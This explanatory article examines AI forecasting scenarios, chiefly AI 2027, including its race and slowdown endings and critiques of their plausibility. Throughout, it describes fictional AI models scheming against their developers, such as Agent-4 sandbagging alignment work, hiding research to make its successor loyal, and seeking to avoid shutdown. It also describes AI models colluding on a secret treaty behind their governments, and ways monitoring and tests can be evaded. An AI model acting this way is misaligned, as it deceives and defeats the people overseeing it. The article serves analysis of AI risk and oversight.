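# AI scenario forecasts in which the leading project must slow down or keep racing

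## What a branching takeoff scenario is

A branching takeoff scenario is a story about the arrival of very capable AI that gives dates for its events and splits at one decision into two or more endings. The decision comes during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level at AI research to far beyond human ability. The leading project, meaning the company or state programme with the most capable AI, finds signs that its best model is working against it while a rival is close behind. The project can slow down and use its lead to fix its models, or it can keep racing.

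The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published on April 3, 2025. Its leading project is OpenBrain, a fictional US company, and the main rival is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. OpenBrain automates its research with a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-4. By the autumn of 2027, its safety researchers have circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to slow down. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps going, and by 2030 misaligned AIs run nearly everything and kill almost all humans. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, and humans stay in control.

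### Scenario, probability forecast and plan

A scenario forecast describes one concrete chain of events as a best guess. To accompany the story, two members of the same team also made a probability forecast, which attaches odds to a defined event. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assume that AI able to do the job of the best human coder, faster and cheaply, arrives in March 2027. They then estimate when superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, will follow. Their median is April 2028, and their 80% interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. In the story's race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. A reader who sees only the story won't know that the forecast's interval is more than seventy years wide.

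A branching scenario also differs from a recommended plan. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, looks much like its predecessor, *AI 2027*, but its authors call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) described the core of the plan as an international deal with a "verified slowdown". *AI 2027*'s stated goal is instead "predictive accuracy", including in its slowdown ending. Its authors think slowing down is a better choice than racing, but they do not endorse many of the steps that follow in either branch.

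Governments and think tanks also write sets of scenarios for planning, which are not best guesses. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK government's science office (GO-Science), combines six uncertainties into five contrasting futures. It leaves out any response by the UK government so that officials can test policies against each future. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives each of its five scenarios two possible paths, which makes ten endings.

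### What the branch adds

Both endings of AI 2027 start with the same suspect model, the same rival, and the same gap between the leading project and that rival. They differ in one decision, and the reader can follow its consequences. The comparison only loosely resembles a controlled experiment, because the writers also choose everything that happens after the fork.

The authors wrote the race ending first, continuing the story with what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they returned to the branch point and asked what would most likely lead from there to humans remaining in control. Because they chose the good outcome in advance, the slowdown ending describes how things might look if slowing down worked, and the two endings are not evidence that it would.

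In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*), co-author Eli Lifland explained why the scenario has two endings. The team wanted to see which decisions separated success from failure, and they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They also tried for a while to write a slowdown that would still end well if two or three months were too short to solve the problem. They could not write one that seemed realistic, because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were too hard to justify.

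### Misalignment and realignment

A model is misaligned when it has goals other than those its developers meant to give it. Developers describe the intended behaviour in a document, which AI 2027 calls the Spec, and train the model to follow it. They cannot look inside the model to check whether the training worked. In the scenario, the training fails because it mostly rewards success at hard tasks. A smaller part of it rewards honesty, but where no one can check the model's answers, claims that only look honest are rewarded as much as honest ones.

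AI 2027 distinguishes two degrees of misalignment. Agent-3 has the milder form. It produces what looks good to OpenBrain instead of what is good, but it is not plotting against the company. Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned, which means it knows its goals differ from OpenBrain's and works against the company to pursue them.

Realignment means replacing or retraining a misaligned model so that it has the intended goals. OpenBrain's safety team proposes to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3, and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even if that successor is less capable. This takes time, which reduces the leading project's lead over its competitors.

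### The progress multiplier

How much can happen in a few months depends on how fast research is moving. AI 2027 measures this speed with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. Algorithmic research means finding better ways to turn computing power ("compute") into capability. In early 2026 in the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, so one week of work with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as 1.5 weeks without it.

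The multiplier does not apply to AI progress as a whole. By the authors' estimate about half of progress has come from better algorithms and half from more compute, and AI researchers do nothing to speed up the delivery of chips in the short run. When the multiplier reaches 10, one half of progress runs at ten times its old speed and the other half at its old speed:

overall speed = (½ × 10) + (½ × 1) = 5.5

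AI 2027 rounds this to about 5. The table applies the same calculation to the multipliers the scenario gives OpenBrain at other dates. The last column, calculated from the scenario's half-and-half split, is only a rough guide because it treats the two halves as independent.

| Date in the story | Progress multiplier | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 |
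| March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5.5 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 13 |
| September 2027 | 50 | 25.5 |

The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish. In September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human, but they speed up algorithmic progress only by a factor of 50 because experiments need compute. The multiplier is also relative to the speed of human research, so a multiplier of 100 brings forward both the discoveries that human researchers would have made anyway and the point at which they would have run out of easy ones. If human research would have hit diminishing returns after five to ten years, research at 100 times the speed would hit them after 18 to 37 days.

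The multiplier also makes takeoff very short in these forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that humans working alone on software would need about four years to get from the first AI that matches the best coders to one that matches the best researchers, unless the first AI already does both. They estimate that the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 over that period, and their simulation shortens the four years to roughly 0.3 years, or under four months. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, they wrote that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. Nobody has measured a multiplier of 25, and the speed of the takeoff in the story depends on guesses like this.

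### Lag and catch-up time

A lead measured in months can mean two things. The lag is the number of months since the leader reached the rival's current capability. The catch-up time is the number of months the rival would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped advancing. If the lag is two months and the rival advances at half the leader's speed, the catch-up time is four months.

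AI 2027 gives those figures for DeepCent in August 2027. The people at OpenBrain who argue against a pause cite the two-month lead. But if OpenBrain stopped completely, DeepCent would need the full catch-up time to draw level, which is longer than two months as long as DeepCent stays slow.

### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Five people wrote the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, supplied the overall vision. His earlier scenario, written in 2021, got many things wrong but foresaw developments such as US controls on chip exports. Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy, joined around mid-2024. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked out the compute and security forecasts, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote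 the text to make it readable.

The team drafted the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people act as companies, governments and AIs in a scenario, and on comments from over 100 people, including several dozen experts in AI governance or technical work.

The site also carries research supplements with a good deal of mathematics in them, but the story is mostly not derived from them. Lifland told AXRP that the team used the compute numbers directly in the scenario. The forecasts of when takeoff starts and how long it lasts came later, when moving the story by a year would have required extensive rewriting. They influenced the spacing of some milestones but otherwise mainly serve to explain the team's reasoning.

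The year in the title has also caused confusion. In a note to *AI 2027*, its five authors describe its timing as "something like our mode", the mode being the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the odds were even, were later. The median falls after the mode when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, so someone can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still put well under half of the probability on 2027 or earlier. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began and had moved later by publication, while Lifland's was around 2031. The authors have since revised their dates in both directions.

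### What a scenario can and cannot show

Writing a scenario out in full tests whether it is coherent. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the group's own work. While drafting its plan, the group wanted the US and China to agree on a pause before AI could match the best coders. It then noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist, so it had to add a crash programme to build it. An abstract call for a treaty would have left that gap hidden. Writing out the scenario also exposes assumptions about behaviour, such as that a government will keep to an agreement when it has every incentive to break it.

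A scenario cannot show how likely its own path is. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) states that the probability of two things both happening cannot exceed the probability of either one. Each added detail therefore lowers the probability of the whole scenario, or at best leaves it unchanged. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the full sequence has about an 11% chance. Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10 or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs have in AI 2027, and those goals are one detail among hundreds. Readers tend to feel that detail makes a story more likely, because vivid, specific events are easier to imagine and therefore seem more probable, an effect that can also influence the writers.

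A scenario's broad outline can be likely even if its exact details are not, since any future described closely enough includes many details that nobody would have predicted. Lifland says he and his co-authors wrote what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned and whether the government would step in, and filled in the rest to be concrete. They couldn't simply choose the most likely event at every step, because that would have made the story too uneventful. If something drastic has a 3% chance of happening each month, the safest guess for any one month is that it won't happen, but the chance of it happening at least once in two years is about 52%.

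Readers will have more trouble telling which details affect the outcome. A different legal form for OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department would not change the story. In March 2027, OpenBrain's models also switch from reasoning in words that people can read, known as a chain of thought, to reasoning in strings of numbers that people cannot follow. AI 2027 acknowledges in a side box that without this switch, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic. The main narrative doesn't indicate that the switch matters so much more than the form of the contract.

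The two endings of a branching scenario need not be equally likely. The AI Futures Project found the race ending more plausible than the slowdown ending. Presenting only two endings can also make it seem that no one had any other options. The AI Futures Project considers anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of the method, and proposes writing many more scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points.

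## How the leading project in AI 2027 comes to choose

OpenBrain spends the nine months before the October 2027 vote handing its work to models whose goals it can't check. Each model helps train and supervise the next. By the time the safety team has evidence against Agent-4, the company depends on the model and would lose far more by stopping than it would have in January.

### From Agent-2 to Agent-4

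Agent-2 arrives in January 2027. AI 2027 describes it as mostly aligned, although it flatters its users and repeats OpenBrain's position on any subject where the company has one. In tests, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive on its own if it escaped, by hacking into servers, installing copies of itself and avoiding detection. The tests don't show whether it would try.

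OpenBrain keeps the model in-house, and very few people learn what it can do. In a note, AI 2027 puts the group at 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials, with several spies among them. Of the 200 staff, 140 work on making the models more capable and ten on alignment. In February China steals Agent-2, and the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team.

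In AI 2027, Agent-3 follows in March, and the safety team has a three-step plan for it: use existing methods to get it to follow the Spec, test and monitor it until they are satisfied, and then use it to help align its successor. The first step partly succeeds, since Agent-3 is not plotting against anyone but is not reliably truthful either. The second step is inconclusive, because Agent-3 would behave the same way whether it had absorbed the Spec, would change once its circumstances changed, or was biding its time. OpenBrain moves on to the third step anyway. The company's general attitude is that its methods seem to work and that anyone who objects has to prove otherwise.

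The safety team's work on honesty runs into the same problem. Agent-3 is caught lying less often as its training goes on, which could mean that it has become more honest or better at lying. People need several days to check one day of its work.

In May, a new rule on security clearances also leads OpenBrain to sideline or fire some staff who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. Over the summer, Agent-3 begins to advise the company on allocating its resources and managing its relationship with the government. When the President wonders in August whether the AIs are really on America's side, OpenBrain tells him that they are fully obedient, although its own tests never established this.

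Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and then gets much more training. By September it is better at AI research than any human. The authors' best guess is that it wants to keep doing research, to grow in knowledge and influence, and to avoid being shut down. They are unsure, and think it quite plausible that such a model would also care about people to some extent.

OpenBrain trusts Agent-4 to run much of its daily operation. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity, because it is the best hacker available and OpenBrain fears another theft. Copies of Agent-3 still read every line of code that Agent-4 writes, but they cannot follow its internal reasoning. OpenBrain also lacks the computing power to monitor all of that reasoning. AI 2027 imagines a monitoring budget of 1% of the company's computing power, spent on a model that needs a tenth as much computing power to run as Agent-4.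 That would cover about a tenth of Agent-4's processing.

Agent-4's most important job will be designing its successor, Agent-5, which OpenBrain will let it do if it continues to look aligned. The company expects Agent-5 to follow the Spec, but Agent-4 intends to make it loyal to Agent-4. In the meantime, Agent-4 sandbags, or deliberately does poor work, on the small share of alignment research that might expose it.

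Agent-4 does not try to escape. Lifland explained why to AXRP in August 2026. A few companies control most of the advanced chips, so an escaped model would soon fall behind the models still inside those companies. A model that stays can become the company's main adviser and later the government's. OpenBrain's leaders therefore never see a dramatic incident and have only test results to base their decision on.

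### The evidence against Agent-4

One set of results comes from adding noise, meaning random disturbances, to copies of Agent-4. Noise should make a model perform worse, but it improves Agent-4's performance on some alignment tasks, though not on most other tasks. This would make sense if Agent-4 were devoting some of its ability to sabotaging alignment work, because the noise could disrupt the sabotage. The improvement could also mean nothing. Researchers in the story are used to results they can't explain, such as one prompt working better than another.

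The safety team also has interpretability probes, which are detectors trained to recognise patterns inside a model associated with bad behaviour, such as plotting against people or hiding backdoors in code. The probes suggest that copies of Agent-4 often think about deception and AI takeover. Some of this is innocent, since Agent-4's alignment research requires it to think about these subjects, but the probes also fire when it is working on something else. Agent-4's defenders answer that the probes give false alarms, and OpenBrain can't rule out that every alarm is false. With so many copies, even a good detector would produce many false alarms. If a probe wrongly flagged one innocent copy in a thousand (an invented rate), it would flag 300 of the 300,000 copies.

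The third finding concerns OpenBrain's methods more than Agent-4 itself. The safety team builds deliberately misaligned test models, then puts them through the usual training and checks. The misalignment survives the training, and the checks fail to detect it. This doesn't prove that Agent-4 is misaligned, but it makes the tests Agent-4 has passed much weaker evidence that it is aligned. Agent-4 can also recognize some of those tests, which offer a fake opportunity to misbehave, because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work.

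How far all this should move someone depends a lot on where they start. Suppose a committee member gives a 10% chance that Agent-4 is scheming, and thinks that the noise result and the probe alarms are each three times as likely if it is. If the two results are independent, the evidence multiplies the odds by nine:

1:9 × 3 × 3 = 9:9, or a 50% chance

A member who starts at 1% ends at about 8%. These figures are illustrative, and the results may not be independent, because one harmless quirk in Agent-4 could cause both. Still, the two members could read the same memo, reason correctly, and disagree about whether Agent-4 is probably working against the company. They might still agree on what to do, because an 8% chance that the company's chief researcher is working against it is a strong reason to stop using Agent-4, unless stopping carries a similar risk.

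The scenario assumes that OpenBrain finds some evidence of Agent-4's scheming. AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch scheming of this kind, because Agent-4 is better than people at the work that would expose it, and it is uncertain how hard a real company would look. If OpenBrain had found nothing, nobody would have called a vote, and the company would have gone on to build Agent-5.

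### From the memo to the vote

The safety researchers set out their case in an internal memo and propose going back to Agent-3. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is only circumstantial and a rival is close behind, so they keep using Agent-4.

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times. The public learns that Agent-4 exists, that it may be out of control, and that it could do most white-collar jobs and help make biological weapons. Congress sends subpoenas to officials, executives and alignment researchers. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

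The White House, already nervous about the speed of progress, now also worries that the AIs may be misaligned, that OpenBrain has become too powerful, and that people will lose their jobs. It considers replacing OpenBrain's CEO but backs off when employees protest. Instead it expands an existing Defense Department contract to create the Oversight Committee, on which several government employees join the company's leaders. The White House then tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has fixed this.

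The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress now happen in weeks, that the whole project depends on a model that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it creates a serious chance of an AI takeover.

Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. They think the US could protect the lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiating a last-minute treaty. They consider both options extreme and unlikely.

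The CEO pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise in which OpenBrain would give Agent-4 more safety training and monitor it more closely while research continued at almost full speed. The safety team has already seen in its test models that misalignment can survive training undetected, so more of the same training might remove the warning signs without fixing the problem. Better monitoring would help more if OpenBrain had a monitor that could understand Agent-4.

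In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 "to continue internal use of Agent-4". In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 "to slow down and reassess", so the endings differ by the votes of two of its ten members. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. Both are just as strong in the race ending, because the story is identical up to the vote. They therefore explain why a slowdown could win, but not why the committee votes differently in the two endings.

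### Would the committee vote to slow down?

The members have a lot to lose by slowing down. Company leaders would give up a technical lead that makes them some of the most powerful people in the world. The officials work for a White House that, in August, focused entirely on winning the arms race and asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacentres. Most of the members would probably prefer the CEO's compromise, because it requires them to give up little and still lets them say they have acted.

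Self-interest could also lead committee members to vote for a slowdown. The White House created the committee partly because it feared OpenBrain's power, so an official might welcome a chance to restrain the company. A hostile AI would also take power away from every member, so those who believed the memo would have a selfish reason to slow down. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many members believe the memo.

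The story is ambiguous about whether circumstantial evidence could persuade the decision-makers. In September the company's leaders have the noise results, the probe alarms and the test models, and they carry on. By the October vote the safety team has no important new finding, but the public knows and officials now share the decision. The slowdown therefore results more from the whistleblower's leak than from the strength of the evidence, and it is only by luck that someone willing to leak remains after OpenBrain purges safety sympathisers in May.

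Even the vote to slow down gives the safety team less than it asked for. OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 at first and shuts it down only after further investigation catches it lying. AI 2027 says the evidence by then is enough for OpenBrain's leadership and "would be far more than enough evidence for most people". Starting with restrictions makes the vote easier to believe, because ten people with divided loyalties might well agree to investigate a suspect model further even if they would not agree to shut it down.

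The committee is less plausible. It depends on a government that already has a contract with the company, a scandal large enough to force a change to that contract, and a company that accepts outsiders with real votes. The leak, the subpoenas, the foreign summits, the new committee and the vote also all fall in October, and in the slowdown ending OpenBrain still has time that month to train a replacement model. That would be exceptionally fast, even for a government in a crisis.

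Without the committee, the CEO or the President would decide, because AI 2027 predicts that Congress and the courts would be too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the President. The CEO wants to continue at almost full speed, and the President has spent the year trying to beat China. Either might still be frightened into stopping, but a slowdown looks less likely if one of them decides alone than if ten people vote after hearing directly from the researchers who wrote the memo.

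It is also unclear why Agent-4 lets the vote happen. It runs much of the company and its computer security, so it could presumably find out what the committee was planning and influence what the members saw. In the race ending, Agent-5 does this and keeps alarming evidence from reaching the committee. The slowdown ending therefore depends on Agent-4 being much worse at office politics than its successor, which arrives one month later. That is possible, since OpenBrain trained Agent-4 mainly for research.

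### The odds the authors give

The authors lean towards the race ending as the more likely one, but they have said little about how much more likely they think it is. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, said to Lifland in August 2026 that the team thought the race ending more likely, Lifland did not dispute it. He said they considered both endings plausible, but gave no percentage for either. He added that he and his co-authors differ on the exact probability that things would go well after a slowdown, though they all agree that the people in that ending could not be very confident of success.

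The slowdown ending requires the committee to choose a slowdown and the slowdown to work, so its probability can be lower than the probability that the committee votes to slow down. If the committee had a 50% chance of choosing a slowdown, and a slowdown had a 50% chance of working, the good outcome would have a probability of 25%. Someone can therefore agree with the authors that the race ending is more likely and still think that a real committee would probably choose to slow down.

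### The objection that there are only two choices

AI 2027 has only two endings, but OpenBrain and the government have other options in the story. OpenBrain could take Agent-4 off cybersecurity and the design of Agent-5 while still using it for narrower research. Before the vote, the government could give OpenBrain the computing power of its US competitors, a plan the White House has had ready since August, so that a pause would set OpenBrain back less. In the slowdown ending, the government does this only after the vote.

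The committee gives too little attention to a treaty. China approaches American diplomats about arms control in August without success, and in October it publicly joins the call for a pause. China may only want time to catch up, and a treaty would need a way to verify that both sides comply. Even so, those who argue for continuing treat an agreement as far-fetched although China has been asking for one. The vote seems like a choice between safety and keeping the lead partly because the US never seriously tested whether it could have both.

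The two endings of AI 2027 were never meant to cover every possibility, according to its authors. AI 2027 says they explored many other branches while working on the scenario, and it invites readers to write their own from wherever they think the story first goes wrong. The authors planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. They also say that neither ending is a recommendation.

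This fairly describes what they intended, but it does not fully answer the objection. Readers see only the two endings, so they cannot judge whether the authors left out a better option because it was unrealistic or because nobody developed it. A disclaimer in a side box does little to change the impression the main story leaves.

The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only one month behind, and changes what happens after the company learns that Agent-4 is misaligned. The group's plan in *AI 2040* differs more from the October vote. Axios reported that the plan would slow research, force laboratories to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. OpenBrain's committee could not have done most of this in one meeting, and much of it would have had to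 start long before anyone suspected Agent-4.

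## The slowdown ending and the objections to it

After the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain takes about three months to get from a model it suspects is misaligned to one its researchers believe is aligned. It keeps developing AI throughout, but slows down by going back to a weaker kind of model, whose reasoning people can read, and building up again from there. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending.

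### How OpenBrain catches Agent-4

OpenBrain doesn't shut Agent-4 down at once, but it locks the shared memory that half a million copies of the model have been using to share thoughts. The copies now have to send messages in English on Slack, where weaker models can read everything they write.

Agent-4 has told many lies by this point, and its copies can no longer easily agree on how to keep them up. Many copies have to invent new lies to protect the old ones, and the alignment team collects the new lies as training data for a lie detector. OpenBrain ignored its earlier lie detectors because they gave too many false alarms.

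The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it about five times as much expertise and makes groupthink less likely. The enlarged team questions Agent-4 about its research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It asks the same questions of frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, keeping them apart. Every version claims the techniques are too complicated for humans to understand, an excuse simple enough for each to come up with alone. But the researchers know the field well enough to ask about the details, and the versions contradict one another.

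Police question suspects separately for the same reason. People who tell the truth agree without trying, while liars have to guess what the others will say. If each question had four equally believable false answers and two copies chose among them independently, their answers to ten questions would all match about once in a million tries. But copies of one model are not independent. Versions made a week apart share nearly all of their training, so they might well invent the same story. The slowdown ending assumes that they differ enough to contradict each other.

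With the new lie detector, the team rechecks Agent-4's earlier statements and works out what it was hiding. Agent-4 had mostly solved interpretability, and people could understand at least some of the results. It withheld the results to use them to make Agent-5 loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and restarts Agent-3 and other older models. It has lost its best researcher but gained a major discovery, which a real company that caught a scheming model could not count on finding.

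### Safer-1 and Safer-2

The team explores dozens of research ideas and puts the most resources into faithful chain of thought. A chain of thought is faithful if the reasoning a model writes down is the reasoning it uses. Safer-1 is the first model built this way.

OpenBrain builds Safer-1 from the basic training of Agent-2 and leaves out the internal memory that let later models think in strings of numbers. It adds paraphrasers, programs that reword the model's thoughts, to remove any message hidden in the exact choice of words. On large tasks, separate copies of the model make the plan, explain it and carry it out. OpenBrain also avoids training the thoughts themselves to look good, because punishing thoughts about deception could teach Safer-1 to stop writing them down.

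Safer-1 is much slower at research than Agent-4. It is still misaligned, because its training rewards much the same things as Agent-4's did. But it can't plot much without writing its plans where people will read them.

The researchers can now change the training, read the new model's reasoning, and compare it with the Spec. They could not do this with Agent-3, whose good behaviour fitted several explanations. Suppose the Spec demands honesty, and a model writes that it will admit a mistake because a checker would find it anyway. The training has then taught it to avoid being caught, and the researchers know to try something else. For example, they might spend 40% of the compute budget on alignment training instead of 1%.

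The researchers train many misaligned models before they find a method that works. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. In the story, Safer-2 actually has the goals in the Spec.

*Thoughts on AI 2027* gives the personal view of a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of superintelligence. The essay approves of the readable reasoning and the paraphrasers, but warns that trying many methods and selecting hard for models that seem safe is still a way of training them to seem safe, even if nobody trains the thoughts directly.

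OpenBrain's plan needs a chain of thought that is almost perfectly faithful, especially if good training methods are rare. In a hypothetical case where OpenBrain tries 100 methods, two of them work, and reading the chain of thought exposes 95% of the failures, the two good methods pass and so do about five of the 98 bad ones. A method that passes then has only a 29% chance of being good. If reading the chain of thought exposed 99.9% of the failures, the chance would be about 95%.

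Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors explain in a note to the scenario that Agent-4 helps train Safer-1 because research now moves too fast for people to keep up alone. OpenBrain thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control, but it is relying on a model it suspects of sabotaging alignment research to help build the tool for checking alignment.

### Safer-3 and Safer-4

Requiring readable reasoning limits a model's capabilities, so OpenBrain gives it up again once it trusts Safer-2. Safer-3 has a more advanced design, similar to Agent-4's. People can't follow Safer-3's reasoning, but Safer-2 can, and people can still read Safer-2's own reasoning as it reports on Safer-3. The check is now indirect and depends on Safer-2 being both honest and right.

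Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, which is far more capable than any human in every field. The plan is for each model to design and oversee the next indefinitely.

| Model | Date in the story | Can people read its reasoning? | Is it aligned? | What people rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | Yes | No | Its chain of thought |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Yes | Yes | Its chain of thought |
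| Safer-3 | February 2028 | No | The researchers think so | Safer-2's oversight and a safety case |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | No | The researchers disagree | Tests and a safety case written mostly by AIs |

Safer-4's safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe to use, seems sound, and the tests suggest that OpenBrain's methods would catch a model working against the company. But AIs wrote most of the safety case and the tests. The alignment team knows that if Safer-4 is misaligned, people won't find out until it is too late. Some members beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind.

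The risk of having each model align its successor depends on whether the process becomes more or less reliable with each step. If each new model had a 95% chance of preserving the right goals, the chance that all of the first 20 would do so is only about 36%. But an aligned model that is better at alignment research than its predecessor should make fewer mistakes. If the risk began at 5% and halved with every step, the total risk would stay just under 10% no matter how many models followed. OpenBrain is counting on that improvement. The risk could also grow with each step, because each model is harder for people to understand than the last, and an undetected mistake in one model affects all its successors.

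### The merger and the return to racing

OpenBrain spends October training Safer-1, which is less capable than the model it had in September. In November, to protect what remains of OpenBrain's lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. He effectively shuts down the most advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five largest US competitors and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from a fifth to a half.

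By December DeepCent has caught up anyway. China expects America to pull far ahead soon because of its extra compute, so it wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if they don't. Diplomats discuss a complete pause, a joint research project and an international regulator.

Any deal between the two governments needs a way to catch cheating, and several exist. The simplest is to switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm it. A country could hide some chips, but a secret cluster with 5% of the old computing power would do research at only about 5% of the old speed. A less drastic option is to lock each chip in a tamper-resistant box with a device that reports what the chip is doing. Engineers on both sides think this could work, but their leaders are not convinced and neither side wants to be seen giving in, so the governments reach no agreement.

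The US has another chance to slow down in February. The President asks Safer-3 for advice, and it describes three strategies: hold back and let China win, race hard, or make a deal. Safer-3 still sees some risk of losing control of its successors. It thinks it could reduce that risk with more time, which a deal could provide. After consulting the Oversight Committee, the President chooses to race.

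In the slowdown ending, the slowdown lasts four months before the US chooses to resume racing, at a point when its AI is advising that caution would help. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, wants real AI development to go much more slowly than the characters ever try. When the AI Futures Project presented its 2040 plan, he told Axios that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

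### The treaty between the two AIs

China's leaders know what happened with Agent-4, and they suspect their own model is misaligned too. They can't stop to rebuild it without falling further behind. Hundreds of experts claim to have a quick solution, and the leaders order DeepCent to use one. DeepCent picks a strategy that seems convincing to everyone in the room.

By June 2028, Safer-4 strongly suspects that the new Chinese model, DeepCent-2, is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats offer to prove it if China lets them examine the model, but China suspects a trick. The diplomats then offer a set of tests that China can run itself. DeepCent-2 passes, but it has been in charge of security at the datacentres where the tests take place.

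In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, perhaps through hints in its public writing that it could later deny. DeepCent-2 admits that it cares nothing for China and offers to betray the country. The two models quickly agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space, DeepCent-2 will get the rest, and Safer-4 can do more or less as it likes on Earth.

Neither model trusts the other to keep the bargain, so they decide to design a new AI together, Consensus-1, which will put enforcing the treaty above any later order. Both countries will replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. The countries don't have to find every old chip, because once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack would first have to defeat its own AI.

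The models also write an ordinary public peace treaty that gives both countries most of what they want. DeepCent-2 shows its leaders only this version, but Safer-4 tells the White House everything. The governments sign, and work on the new chips begins. Around 2030, AI systems help protesters in China overthrow the Communist Party, and most countries later join a world government under obvious American control.

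The Americans cannot check most of this because only Safer-4 can interpret DeepCent-2's messages, and the White House has to rely on its interpretation. Lifland told AXRP that the race ending contains a very similar deal, except that both AIs are misaligned. The two deals would look much the same to the White House. The treaty in the slowdown ending is good for humans only because Safer-2 was really aligned and its alignment persisted through two more generations of models.

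### Whether a few months would be enough

MIRI's essay describes the slowdown ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles" and the race ending as the only realistic one. Its author recognises the slowdown ending as an exercise in hope, and thinks such exercises are worthwhile if readers know what they are. The two sides largely agree that the ending is optimistic. AI 2027 states that it "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and also depends on luck and on decent people winning power struggles.

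The best defence of the timetable is that AIs do nearly all the work. By the scenario's estimate, hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same research alone. But people still have to read the reports, argue about them and decide what to believe, and that part doesn't go faster.

Suppose the job would take people five years, and AIs can do it 20 times as fast. The AIs would finish in three months, but only if people did none of the work. If a tenth of it needed human judgement at normal speed, the job would take almost nine months. OpenBrain could avoid that delay by letting AIs judge the results as well, but it would then have no independent check on the AIs' judgement.

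*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on the website of the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why using AIs to do alignment research could go wrong even if they aren't plotting. Training removes the mistakes that human reviewers notice, so most of those left are ones they miss. AIs also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and they may defend a solution with arguments that people can't evaluate. Copies of the same model tend to share errors, so agreement among a thousand of them may be little better evidence than one copy's answer. A company could have many individually reasonable results and still be far too confident in the conclusion it draws from them.

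The last problem is especially serious for the Safer models, because OpenBrain uses each one to check the next. The paper presents two leading ways forward. One is generalisation, which means training AIs on work people can check and hoping they behave as well on work people can't. The other is scalable oversight, which means using AIs to help people supervise stronger AIs. OpenBrain depends on both and has a few months to get them right.

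### What experiments had shown by late 2026

By 2026, researchers were testing parts of OpenBrain's plan on real models. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* described an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Claude proposed training methods and data, tried them, and used their scores on public safety tests to improve them.

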